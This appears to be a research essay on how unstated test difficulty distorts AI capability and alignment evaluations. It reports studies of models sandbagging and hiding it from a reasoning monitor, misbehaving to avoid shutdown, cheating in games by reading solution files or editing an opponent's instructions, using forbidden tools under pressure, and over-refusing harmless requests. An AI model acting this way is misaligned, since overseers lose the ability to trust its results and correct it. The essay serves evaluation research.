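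In AISI's and METR's data, a task that takes people ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful attempt that used the fewest. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and a failure there may have nothing to do with the model's skill.

Extra budget helps more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any answer was right.

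| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (software tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

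The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench is the real exception, since a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied a lot between models.

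McFadyen and colleagues also compared the model's repeated attempts with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback would make an exam much easier, but it is often realistic in hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. Someone with a written biology plan gets no comparable signal until they try it in a laboratory. Feedback that makes a cyber test realistic would therefore make a biology test too easy.

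### Repeated attempts

Irregular's results on ten long attack scenarios depend heavily on how attempts are counted. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, so the number of scenarios solved at least once better reflects the danger. If the first failure would alert the defenders, the average success rate is more relevant.

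Companies can also count attempts on the same benchmark differently. OpenAI ran ExploitBench five times per flaw and gave Astra credit for everything it achieved in any of the five runs, which produced the score of 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an average per run. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 of 16 stages, or 74%, with up to 300 turns per run. Comparing this 74% with Astra's 100% would mean comparing an average run with the combined results of five.

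### Elicitation and the recognizer's language model

Elicitation affects the results of these tests much as the language model did in speech recognition. Lee and Chen's test sentences looked much harder when the recognizer ran without its language model, although the recordings were the same. Similarly, a simulated network has the same defences whether the AI model may use 2.5 million tokens or 50 million. An evaluator who estimated the network's difficulty from failures at the smaller budget would partly be measuring the test setup.

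AI evaluators need to test models both under prescribed conditions and at their best, as speech laboratories did with their systems in 1993. Testing every model on the same fixed budget makes the results comparable, and testing with a generous budget shows what a determined user could achieve.

AISI also kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, models succeeded so often that no time horizon could be calculated. The limit makes old tasks hard enough to be useful for measurement again, much as added noise makes a clean recording harder to recognize. The resulting horizons can rank models, but they underestimate what the models can do for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

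The comparison with speech recognition has one limit that matters for safety. A speech laboratory chose its own language model and tested the recognizer it had built, but whoever uses an AI model decides how to elicit its capabilities, and an attacker may have more money and patience than the tester had.

### Tasks that the model may remember

A test is contaminated if the model saw its tasks or their solutions during training. Those tasks are then easier for that model than for an equally skilled one that had never seen them.

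OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are all public. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used it to take over the program. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did far better than Sol and used two previously unreported flaws, so memory can't explain all of its lead.

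A model's memory of a published flaw has some value to an attacker, since many real systems go unrepaired for a long time. But it is poor evidence that the model can find new flaws, which is what OpenAI's Critical threshold is about.

Private tasks avoid most of this problem, but outsiders can't judge how hard they are. The number of tasks can also overstate how much evidence they provide. SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, has 262 tasks drawn from only 19 privately written programs. Tasks from the same program probably share much of their difficulty, so the results are less certain than if each task came from a different program.

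### Biology and chemistry

Most of the biological tests consist of written questions, and the companies often publish human scores for them. On 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and the 80th percentile was about 31%. Astra scored 55.8%. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile as its threshold, while Anthropic uses the average, so a model that scored 25% would count as notable at Anthropic but fall short at OpenAI.

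The test software can matter as much as the threshold. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, and the order of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but a reader who saw scores from only one version would not know that the difference wasn't meaningful.

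Refusals create a bigger problem. In a set of 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.3% correctly, well below the expert consensus of 80%, but it declined to answer many of the others. Counting refusals as correct, as OpenAI does for a cautious upper estimate, raises the score to 90%. The two percentages imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra therefore appears to be below expert level on the raw score but above it on both adjusted scores.

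Human scores don't always show what will be hard for a model, either. OpenAI has one test about mistakes in published laboratory procedures and another about unpublished procedures that experts wrote down from their own work. The 80th percentile of experts was 54% on the published procedures and 36.4% on the unpublished ones, so the second test was apparently harder for people. Astra scored slightly higher on the unpublished procedures, with 48.4% against 41.4%, and so passed only the test that was harder for people. The two tests may also differ in how strictly they are marked.

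Answering questions about experiments is a different task from carrying out experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were given a series of practical virology tasks. Four of the 77 who could use AI models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. At the time, OpenAI's o3 scored about twice the expert average on the virology questions.

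The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The full sequence was so hard for beginners that almost everyone failed, and when both groups' success rates are near zero, a useful amount of help can go undetected. On one step, growing cells, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. Models from late 2026 are also much stronger than those tested. OpenAI says new laboratory studies could still change its conclusion that Astra deserves a High rating in biology.

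Anthropic's red-teaming, in which experts deliberately look for dangerous uses, falls between question-based tests and laboratory work. The experts found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. The user's knowledge is therefore part of the test conditions, and a plan that a specialist can easily get right with the model may be hard for a beginner. Ratings also depend on the rater. Of three chemistry experts, two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chemistry generally gets less attention than biology. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests and uses them to rate both fields together.

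Both companies use harmless stand-ins to test for the more advanced threat of new biological weapons. The best documented is Anthropic's test of designing RNA sequences, in which 57 human participants had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing time and a million tokens, made eight attempts, and predicted the sequences' measured properties better than 90% of the participants. In a second version, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Anthropic notes that this version isn't comparable with the human results because the participants had no such reports.

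Another pair of tests shows how an unstated condition could mislead readers. Both companies worked with Dyno Therapeutics on predicting whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble.

| | OpenAI's version | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 5,000 | none |
| Internet access | yes | no |
| Level that counts as notable | correlation of 0.60, chosen with expert advice | doing better than a simple use of ESM-2, a public protein model |
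| Result | Astra: 0.53, below | Mythos 5.1: above |

The results for Mythos 5.1 and Astra don't show which model is better, because the companies set different thresholds and used different measures. A summary would show a pass for Mythos 5.1 and a failure for Astra, even though Astra also did much better than ESM-2, which scored 0.29 on OpenAI's version.

### Automated AI research

Tests of AI research can use real work, because AI companies have plenty of it. One OpenAI test uses 41 faults from the company's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI puts below its threshold for High. Most of the tasks start from a known fault, so the model has a hint that there is something to find. In six tasks, the model instead has to rediscover a misbehaving AI model or a faulty training environment without being told what to look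 for. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for these six, which are probably closer to real research because they lack this hint.

Anthropic has a similar test, CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood before engineers found the cause of a problem. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Stating the threshold this way is useful because it connects the score to a target outside the test. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for such work. It may have scored lower because it tended to run shorter investigations on the same token budget, in which case the gap came partly from elicitation.

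The resources models are given also vary a lot. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has five hours and a single processor to improve a small language model, while the original version of the test allows ten hours. In another, it can submit up to three solutions and see their scores before finishing. OpenAI notes that success in small training experiments doesn't show that a model could run a full-sized experiment.

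METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that a task's difficulty also depends on how quickly a researcher can find out whether an idea worked, and on the resources this takes. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where every run produces a clear number. It remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR believes that feedback in much real AI research is sparser and takes more resources to get than in the usual tests. It suspects that Mythos 5.1 can't reliably automate projects lasting several weeks. METR also considers it plausible that training had prepared the model for tasks like the speed contest.

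Anthropic has stopped running many of its older automated research tests, because recent models beat the best human results on them. Its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its researchers now rests mainly on daily use of the model and internal measures of the pace of research. These may well be better evidence than the tests, but outsiders can't inspect most of them, and the daily work has no human baseline or token budget to indicate its difficulty.

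### Showing a capability and ruling it out

For safety decisions, evaluators use test results to try to show either that a model has a dangerous capability or that it doesn't. The difficulty of the test matters in opposite ways for these two purposes.

| | Test easier than the harmful task | Test at least as hard as the harmful task |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | shows little | shows the capability |
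| Model fails | rules the capability out, if elicitation was strong | shows little, unless the two are equally hard |

To see why elicitation matters only for ruling a capability out, suppose that ability and difficulty lie on one scale. A model with ability *θ* succeeds when

θ + e ≥ d

where *e* is what elicitation adds and *d* is the difficulty. Let the harmful task have a difficulty of 10 and the model an ability of 7. The tester's elicitation adds 1, so the model reaches 8 and fails a test of difficulty 9. That test was easier than the harmful task, so the failure looks reassuring. But an attacker whose elicitation adds 4 reaches 11 and succeeds. Weak elicitation can't produce a false pass, but it can easily produce a false failure.

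Few tests can both rule out a dangerous capability and show that it exists, since such a test would have to be exactly as hard as the real task. As models improve, they pass the easier tests, which weakens the case for safety before anyone has shown that the danger is real. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The attacks on the browser and on a hardened operating system, described in the September card, are evidence of dangerous capability because they succeeded against hard targets.

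Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had relied on that result, it might have rated the model lower. OpenAI's own experts had let Astra work for more than a day with web access, the highest reasoning effort and up to 64 parallel copies, whereas Irregular gave it no internet access. Stronger elicitation could explain the different outcomes, but Irregular may also have used harder targets or a stricter definition of "fully hardened". Neither company describes its tests in enough detail to determine the cause.

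The number of attempts also limits what a failure can show. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). It takes about 30 failures in a row to bring that limit below 10%. An attacker who can automate hundreds of attempts might be satisfied with a success rate far below 10%.

In biology, OpenAI still treats failed tests as evidence that a model's dangerous capabilities are limited. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four current tests for the Critical level, including one on predicting how mutations affect a human protein. OpenAI reasons that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate that the more dangerous ability is limited. This is the right form of argument, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI found it difficult to set thresholds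 for the newest tests, and chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. The argument also holds only if the dangerous work requires skill at such predictions, and a team with a laboratory can sometimes use trial and error instead.

Anthropic can no longer make this argument from its own stand-in tests, because Mythos 5.1 passed them. Anthropic calls the tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so passing them doesn't show that the model could help create a new weapon. Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of that level because its experts judged it weak at original ideas and strategy.

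A test can also be easier than intended because it leaks information. OpenAI is retiring a test in which a model had to pick out working proteins from groups of five. Each group contained exactly one. The test was not meant to reveal this, but some earlier versions of Astra inferred it from a label in the test software. If only the exact set counts as correct, random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time without this information and 20% of the time with it. The final version of Astra scored 0%, so the leak didn't inflate its result, but it could have made a failure look like a success.

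Finally, a failure is informative only if the model tried to succeed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance on tests, which would be a further problem with models that notice they are being tested. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their written reasoning still caught nearly all of the underperformance in Sol, but less than 11% in Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such underperformance if Astra attempted it.

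## Unstated difficulty in alignment evaluations

A model may behave well in a test because nothing gave it a reason to behave badly. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its permissions in 48% of cases in OpenAI's test, but would probably have done so less often if the tasks had been easy to finish honestly. The difficulty of an alignment evaluation therefore depends largely on how much reason the tasks give the model to misbehave, which is harder to define than the difficulty of a mathematics problem.

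### Capability and propensity

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, meaning properties defined by what something would do in given circumstances. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it, and one measures its fragility by finding the force that breaks it. They write the same idea for AI models as a probability:

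P(behaviour | π, θ)

Here π stands for the relevant properties of the situation and θ for those of the model. Capabilities and propensities depend on different properties of the situation. Success at arithmetic depends on demands, such as the number of digits. Whether a model gives out forbidden instructions depends more on incentives, such as a user's moral justification, the user's apparent desperation, or signs that someone is watching.

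To measure a propensity, an evaluator would first specify the system, since a model behaves differently with safety filters than without them. The evaluator would then decide which features of the situation should matter, place the test cases on a scale for each feature, and record how often the behaviour occurs at each level. The scale has to be set before the test, and Voudouris and colleagues criticize most uses of item response theory in AI for instead counting an item as difficult only because models failed it. They also don't accept red-teaming as a measurement, because it can show that some prompt makes a model misbehave but not how much provocation that model needs compared with another.

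The paper contains no experiments, and its own example shows how easily an evaluation can measure something other than its target. The example is meant to measure honesty under pressure, but the paper proposes counting instances of disallowed advice. A model that openly refuses to give the advice would get the same score as one that falsely claims not to know it.

### Too little and too much

More ability is always better in a capability test, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best on average. A model that is too willing to take risks would choose the 1% chance of $500, and one that is too cautious would take the certain $10.

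Each item therefore has a band of suitable propensity, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*, instead of a single difficulty:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here *θ* is the model's propensity, σ is the logistic function from item response theory, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. The factor containing *l* falls towards zero when the propensity is too low, and the factor containing *u* falls towards zero when it is too high. If *u* is infinite, only the lower limit matters and the formula becomes the usual two-parameter model of ability.

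The researchers adjust the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band and close to 50% at its limits. If *r* is half the width of the band and *a*₀ is the steepness for a very wide band, they set

a = a₀ + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a × r)²

For the gambling question, they place the band of risk aversion between −3 and 1, so *r* is 2. With an *a*₀ of 1, *a* is 1.65 and *A* is 1.08, which gives these probabilities:

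| Risk aversion | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best choice | 4% | 54% | 100% | 54% | 4% |

To try the method, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would reflect a bias rather than a lack of skill. GPT-4.1 assigned each question its band using written scales. Twelve models then answered the questions under each of seven system prompts, which pushed them to varying degrees towards one extreme or the other, and once without such a prompt.

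The models mostly changed their behavior as instructed. The correlation between the intended and the measured propensity was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Without a prompt, Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.79, so the formula gives it a 63% chance of making the best choice in the gambling example. The method can also produce estimates too uncertain to use, such as −13.7 plus or minus 393 for o1 under one extreme prompt.

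The propensity bands helped a little in predicting which questions a model would get right. On a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the researchers added the band for answering beyond one's knowledge to the 18 demand levels of Zhou and colleagues. The average prediction score rose from about 0.68 to 0.69, where 0.5 is random guessing. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding three propensities raised the score by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor, and made no reliable difference otherwise.

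This is a sensible way to describe a propensity with two kinds of failure, but the experiment is quite different from a safety test. Models usually face real temptations without being told to give in to them, whereas here a system prompt tells the model to seek risks. The high correlations may therefore mostly show that the model follows instructions.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Refusal is a familiar example of a propensity that a model can have too much or too little of. The evidence on refusal comes from an item response theory study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 usable items. "Success" on an item means giving the response that its benchmark rewards, so a difficult item in a test of harmful requests is one that only the strictest models refuse.

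The table shows which benchmarks belong to each of the three factors that together explained 77% of the variance between models.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests), and in the opposite direction OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (truthful answers) and Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) |
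| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests) and Health-ORSC (health-related requests) |

Five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test refusal of harmful requests, but they are spread over all three factors. A benchmark's intended purpose therefore seems to be a poor guide to which other benchmarks its results agree with.

Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. Scores on both correlated negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could raise a model's scores on the first two benchmarks by making it refuse more requests of every kind, but its OR-Bench-Hard score would fall. Averaging the three scores would partly cancel out these changes and would count refusal twice and over-refusal once.

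Reversing the score on OR-Bench-Hard makes the average more consistent. After the reversal, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the full ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But the reversed average measures strictness rather than safety, so a model that refused every request would rank first. Judging whether a model is strict enough without being too strict requires both scores.

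The same analysis can greatly reduce the number of items a test needs. When a program chose items based on the model's earlier answers, about ten were enough to rank models on each of three benchmarks almost as the full benchmark did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. At 50 items, random selection predicted scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are cautious about the factors. Only 134 models had complete enough data for this part of the study, and the statistical criteria disagreed about whether there are two factors or three. The factor names are unvalidated summaries, and the study doesn't show that any of the benchmarks predicts how safely a model behaves in real use. It also used only one response to each prompt, so it covers few of the situations that could lead an agent to misbehave during a long task.

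### Threats and opportunities

*Harder Than the Task*, a November 2026 paper on benchmarks of organizational work, defines incentives strictly. Under its definition, a task has an incentive structure if another party in the task has different or conflicting interests, or if the model's actions have consequences for the model within the task, such as a shrinking budget or a penalty. The benchmark's own score doesn't count, so telling a model only that it will be graded gives it no incentive in this sense.

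*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested incentive and opportunity separately. It has 35 office scenarios, one for each combination of five threats and seven industries. While working through its tasks, the model comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to protect itself by misbehaving. Ten models went through each scenario 25 times. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the misbehaviour rates of six of the models. Its last column, calculated from these rates, shows how much the threat changed the odds of misbehaviour when there was an opportunity.

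| | Both | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither | Effect of the threat on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% | × 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 14.1% | 35.1% | 0.7% | × 2.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% | × 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 0.3% | × 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% | × 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | too few cases |

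A test with neither a threat nor an opportunity would have rated almost every model as well behaved, and couldn't have distinguished Gemini 3.1 Pro from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

If threats made a test harder the way noise does in the simplest mathematical models, they would multiply every AI model's odds by about the same number. Here the multiplier ranges from 0.8 to 3.1. The value below 1 could be due to chance, since the 875 runs per model come from only 35 scenarios, but the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok is large. An evaluator who tested Gemini with threats and Grok without them could not make their scores comparable with a standard correction.

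Gemini 3.1 Pro was judged to have misbehaved in 34.9% of the runs in which the researchers had removed the opportunity, which is puzzling. It may have found other ways to misbehave, or the judge may have been too strict. The judge, another model called GPT-5 mini, agreed well with a human expert on a sample of 105 responses but sometimes mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones.

A model can't respond to a threat it hasn't noticed, so a low misbehaviour rate may also reflect a lack of ability. Zhang and colleagues checked this by having the judge read each model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the threat, recognized the opportunity and explained its choice in 99.8% of responses, so inattention can't explain its low rate. Gemini 3 Flash did all three in only 30% of responses, although it misbehaved in more than half of them.

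Anthropic's 2025 study of similar behaviour put models under immediate time pressure. Zhang and colleagues left this pressure out of this benchmark so that they could attribute any misbehaviour to the threat itself. The misbehaviour rates from the two studies therefore aren't comparable, even for the same model.

### More pressure and less misbehaviour

Adding pressure to an alignment test sometimes improves behaviour, whereas adding noise to a recording seldom makes it easier to understand. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played text games in which they could cheat, for example by opening a file that contained the solution. In one experiment, the models were told to win, promised rewards and punishments, or told that their existence depended on winning. The wording made little difference overall, but the Claude and Gemini models cheated less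 under greater pressure.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), a study of agents that overstep while trying to help, also found less misbehaviour when more was at stake. The misbehaviour rate was 70.3% when the possible consequences were deaths or major losses, and 88.2% when they were minor fines. Making the environment's feedback less strict raised the rate to 98.7%.

High stakes probably give a model a stronger reason to finish its task but also make it more careful about causing harm. If so, calling a test "high stakes" doesn't show that it is harder unless the evaluator also says what the model could gain by misbehaving and whom it could hurt.

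### The cost of behaving well

A model that can complete its task honestly has little reason to cheat. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests the extreme case, in which a model can complete its task only by using a harmful tool. Each scenario also includes a safe tool that is supposed to achieve the same result, but it always returns an error, and the system tells the model that the error isn't its fault. The instructions explicitly warn the model against the harmful tool.

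The benchmark includes six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines and scarce resources. Each time a model fails to finish, it receives a more insistent message, up to a twelfth level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of choosing the harmful tool, at 79.0% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest.

A rate of 79% is worrying, but it applies to a situation where behaving well means failing the task. It would be useful to know what happens when the safe tool works on the third attempt, or half the time. The design makes it hard to say which part of the difficulty caused the misbehaviour, because by the twelfth message a model has also been working for longer and has seen the safe tool fail repeatedly.

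Roth and colleagues made the games harder in steps. They allowed fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, shuffled a sliding puzzle more thoroughly, and added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, in which players move a stack of disks between pegs. For most models and games, the cheating rate rose steadily over the five levels of difficulty.

The Tower of Hanoi has a clear difficulty scale, because *n* disks require at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 127 for seven. But the incentive to cheat also depends on the model. A model that can easily solve seven disks gains almost nothing by cheating, so its honesty on that puzzle is weak evidence of good character. To compare two models fairly, one could test each with the number of disks at which it wins half of its games without cheating.

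### Clear rules and ambiguous requests

Misbehaviour also depends on how clearly the instructions forbid it. Roth and colleagues tested models under three sets of instructions, which gave only the rules of the game, told the models to follow the rules, or explicitly prohibited cheating. All five models cheated less as the instructions became stricter, but some cheating remained even under the prohibition. A benchmark that states the prohibition is therefore easier to pass than one that leaves the model to infer it.

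Clues about which actions are harmful can matter as much as rules. Sehwag and colleagues renamed harmful tools without changing their functions or the warnings about them. For instance, they replaced a name that mentioned forced privilege escalation with one that mentioned direct access to a log. OpenAI's o4-mini used the harmful tools in 15.8% of cases under their original names and in 59.3% under the harmless-sounding ones. Here the comparison with noise in speech recognition works fairly well, because the right choice stays the same and only the signal that identifies it is weaker.

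Ambiguity is different because it can leave the right choice uncertain. In the main benchmark by Roth and colleagues, the instructions for Wordle don't say whether the model may read other files, but the researchers count reading the solution file as cheating. They left the instructions ambiguous because real instructions are often incomplete, but they acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity. OR-Bench-Hard has a similar problem, because its scores depend on which harmful-looking requests its designers considered acceptable.

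### How hard it is to misbehave

An opportunity to cheat can be obvious or well hidden. Roth and colleagues defined six levels of difficulty for accessing the solution file. At the lowest, the instructions tell the model where the file is. At the highest, the file is encrypted and sits among many irrelevant folders, with the key stored elsewhere. The models cheated less when cheating was harder.

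This scale has well-defined steps, but it mixes a model's propensity to cheat with its capability. A model that never reads the encrypted file may be honest, or it may be unable to find or decrypt the file. More skilled models can use the same opportunity more easily, so a rising cheating rate wouldn't necessarily mean that newer models are less honest.

The kind of opportunity to cheat also matters. In two-player games, a model could cheat by secretly adding text to its opponent's instructions, and in some single-player games it could exploit a bug in the game's code. The table gives the cheating rates of three of the twelve models on the leaderboard.

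| | Exploiting a bug | Reading the opponent's instructions | Editing the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |

Of the twelve models, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often and edited its opponent's instructions most often. Each rate comes from a few dozen runs, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Even so, differences this large make it doubtful that one scale of "willingness to cheat" could describe the results.

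### Long interactions

Most of the games gave each model only a few chances to cheat. Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. The researchers call this behaviour addictive. A simpler explanation is that once a model has found the solution file, its location stays in memory, so cheating takes less effort the next time.

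In either case, the length of the test affects the result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of starting to cheat in each game and never stops once it has started. Over many ten-game series, it would cheat in 5% of first games, in 24% of all games, and at least once in 40% of the series. An evaluator could report any of these figures as the model's cheating rate.

### Tests that look like tests

A model that recognizes a test, as GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of doing, may behave better than it would in real use. Zhang and colleagues tried to make their test harder to recognize by revealing the threats indirectly, through emails and documents, but they did not compare it with an obviously artificial version.

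Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came closer to testing this by using system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. When the models applied this caution to every HarmBench request, their estimated strictness rose by a median of 1.69 units. For a typical request that a model refused half the time, this would raise the refusal rate to about 84%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recognizing a test, because the prompt also told the models how to respond.

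Its main purpose was to find out whether evaluators can detect a model that changes its behaviour for a test. The researchers call this sandbagging, which more often means hiding an ability, but here the models acted more cautiously than usual.

One of their checks, called person-fit, looks for improbable patterns of answers. Suppose a model of a certain strictness should refuse four requests with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 30% and 10%. The chance that it refuses exactly the first two is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 45%. The chance that it refuses exactly the last two is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.06%. Both patterns give a score of two out of four, but the second is so unlikely that an evaluator should look more closely.

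The researchers set the threshold so that the check would flag 10% of normal models. They then applied it to models that were extra cautious in only some cases or in all of them.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every request | 35% |

Each rate comes from about 30 runs. The check works poorly on a model that is cautious throughout, because its answers look like those of a model that is simply stricter. To catch such models, the researchers gave them a 40-item test and compared their strictness with earlier estimates. This second check caught 84% of them, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of runs in each of the three groups, though using both can also flag more normal models than using one.

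Comparison with earlier estimates would not reveal a change if the model had recognized the earlier tests as well, because its recorded strictness would already be too high. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their models were following a prompt, and that a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch. However, person-fit needs only the model's answers, so it could supplement monitoring of written reasoning, which missed most of GPT-6 Astra's concealed underperformance.

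A third check compares a model's answers with stored answers to the same questions. It correctly identified 13 of 14 models accessed through online services. On one service, the results for 33.6% of TruthfulQA items changed over two months, when about 2% would have been normal. Two alignment scores reported under the same model name may therefore not describe the same system.

### Which axes can be graded like noise

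In the car noise test, the correct transcript was the same at 22 dB and at 10 dB, so any extra errors were due to the noise. In an alignment evaluation, a stronger temptation can change what counts as the right behaviour. Bypassing a minor access rule to finish a routine report is misconduct, but bypassing it to prevent a death may be defensible. An evaluator who raises the stakes this way and counts both as failures is partly measuring which exceptions the model treats as justified.

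The axes differ in how far they share this problem:

| Difficulty axis | Possible scale | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the interaction | number of turns or games | the model remembers what it did earlier |
| Cost of behaving well | how often the honest route succeeds | depends on the model's skill |
| Opportunity | steps needed to misbehave | depends on the model's skill |
| Clarity of the instruction | wordings in order of strictness | the steps aren't equal |
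| Strength of the incentive | messages in order of pressure | more pressure can improve behaviour |
| Ambiguity of the request | no obvious scale | can change the right answer |
| Resemblance to a test | no scale that suits every model | depends on what the model recognizes |

Length is the easiest to grade, since an evaluator can count turns. How much a model gives up by behaving well and how hard it is for the model to misbehave can also be put on numerical scales, but an evaluator has to measure the model's relevant skills separately to know what a given level means for that model. Instructions can at least be ranked, much as Furui ranked kinds of speech by spontaneity.

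The strength of an incentive has no unit like the decibel. Sehwag and colleagues wrote twelve messages of increasing intensity for each kind of pressure, but the order reflects how strong the messages seem to the researchers and to the language models that helped write them. The twelfth message is not guaranteed to tempt a particular model more than the sixth. It may even make the scenario look more like a test. This could be why some models cheated less when they were told that their existence was at stake, though Roth and colleagues did not test that explanation.

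How closely a scenario resembles a test is the hardest factor to control. The organizers of the 1993 speech tests could turn the music up or down and then measure the result at the microphone. An evaluator can make a scenario more realistic, but a newer model may detect that it is a test even if its predecessor did not.

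## Reporting a safety score together with its difficulty

A company can follow most of the existing rules for reporting AI evaluations without saying how hard its tests were. The most detailed rules cover chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which readers can use to grade a company's report on a new model. For companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists what to report to its AI Office.

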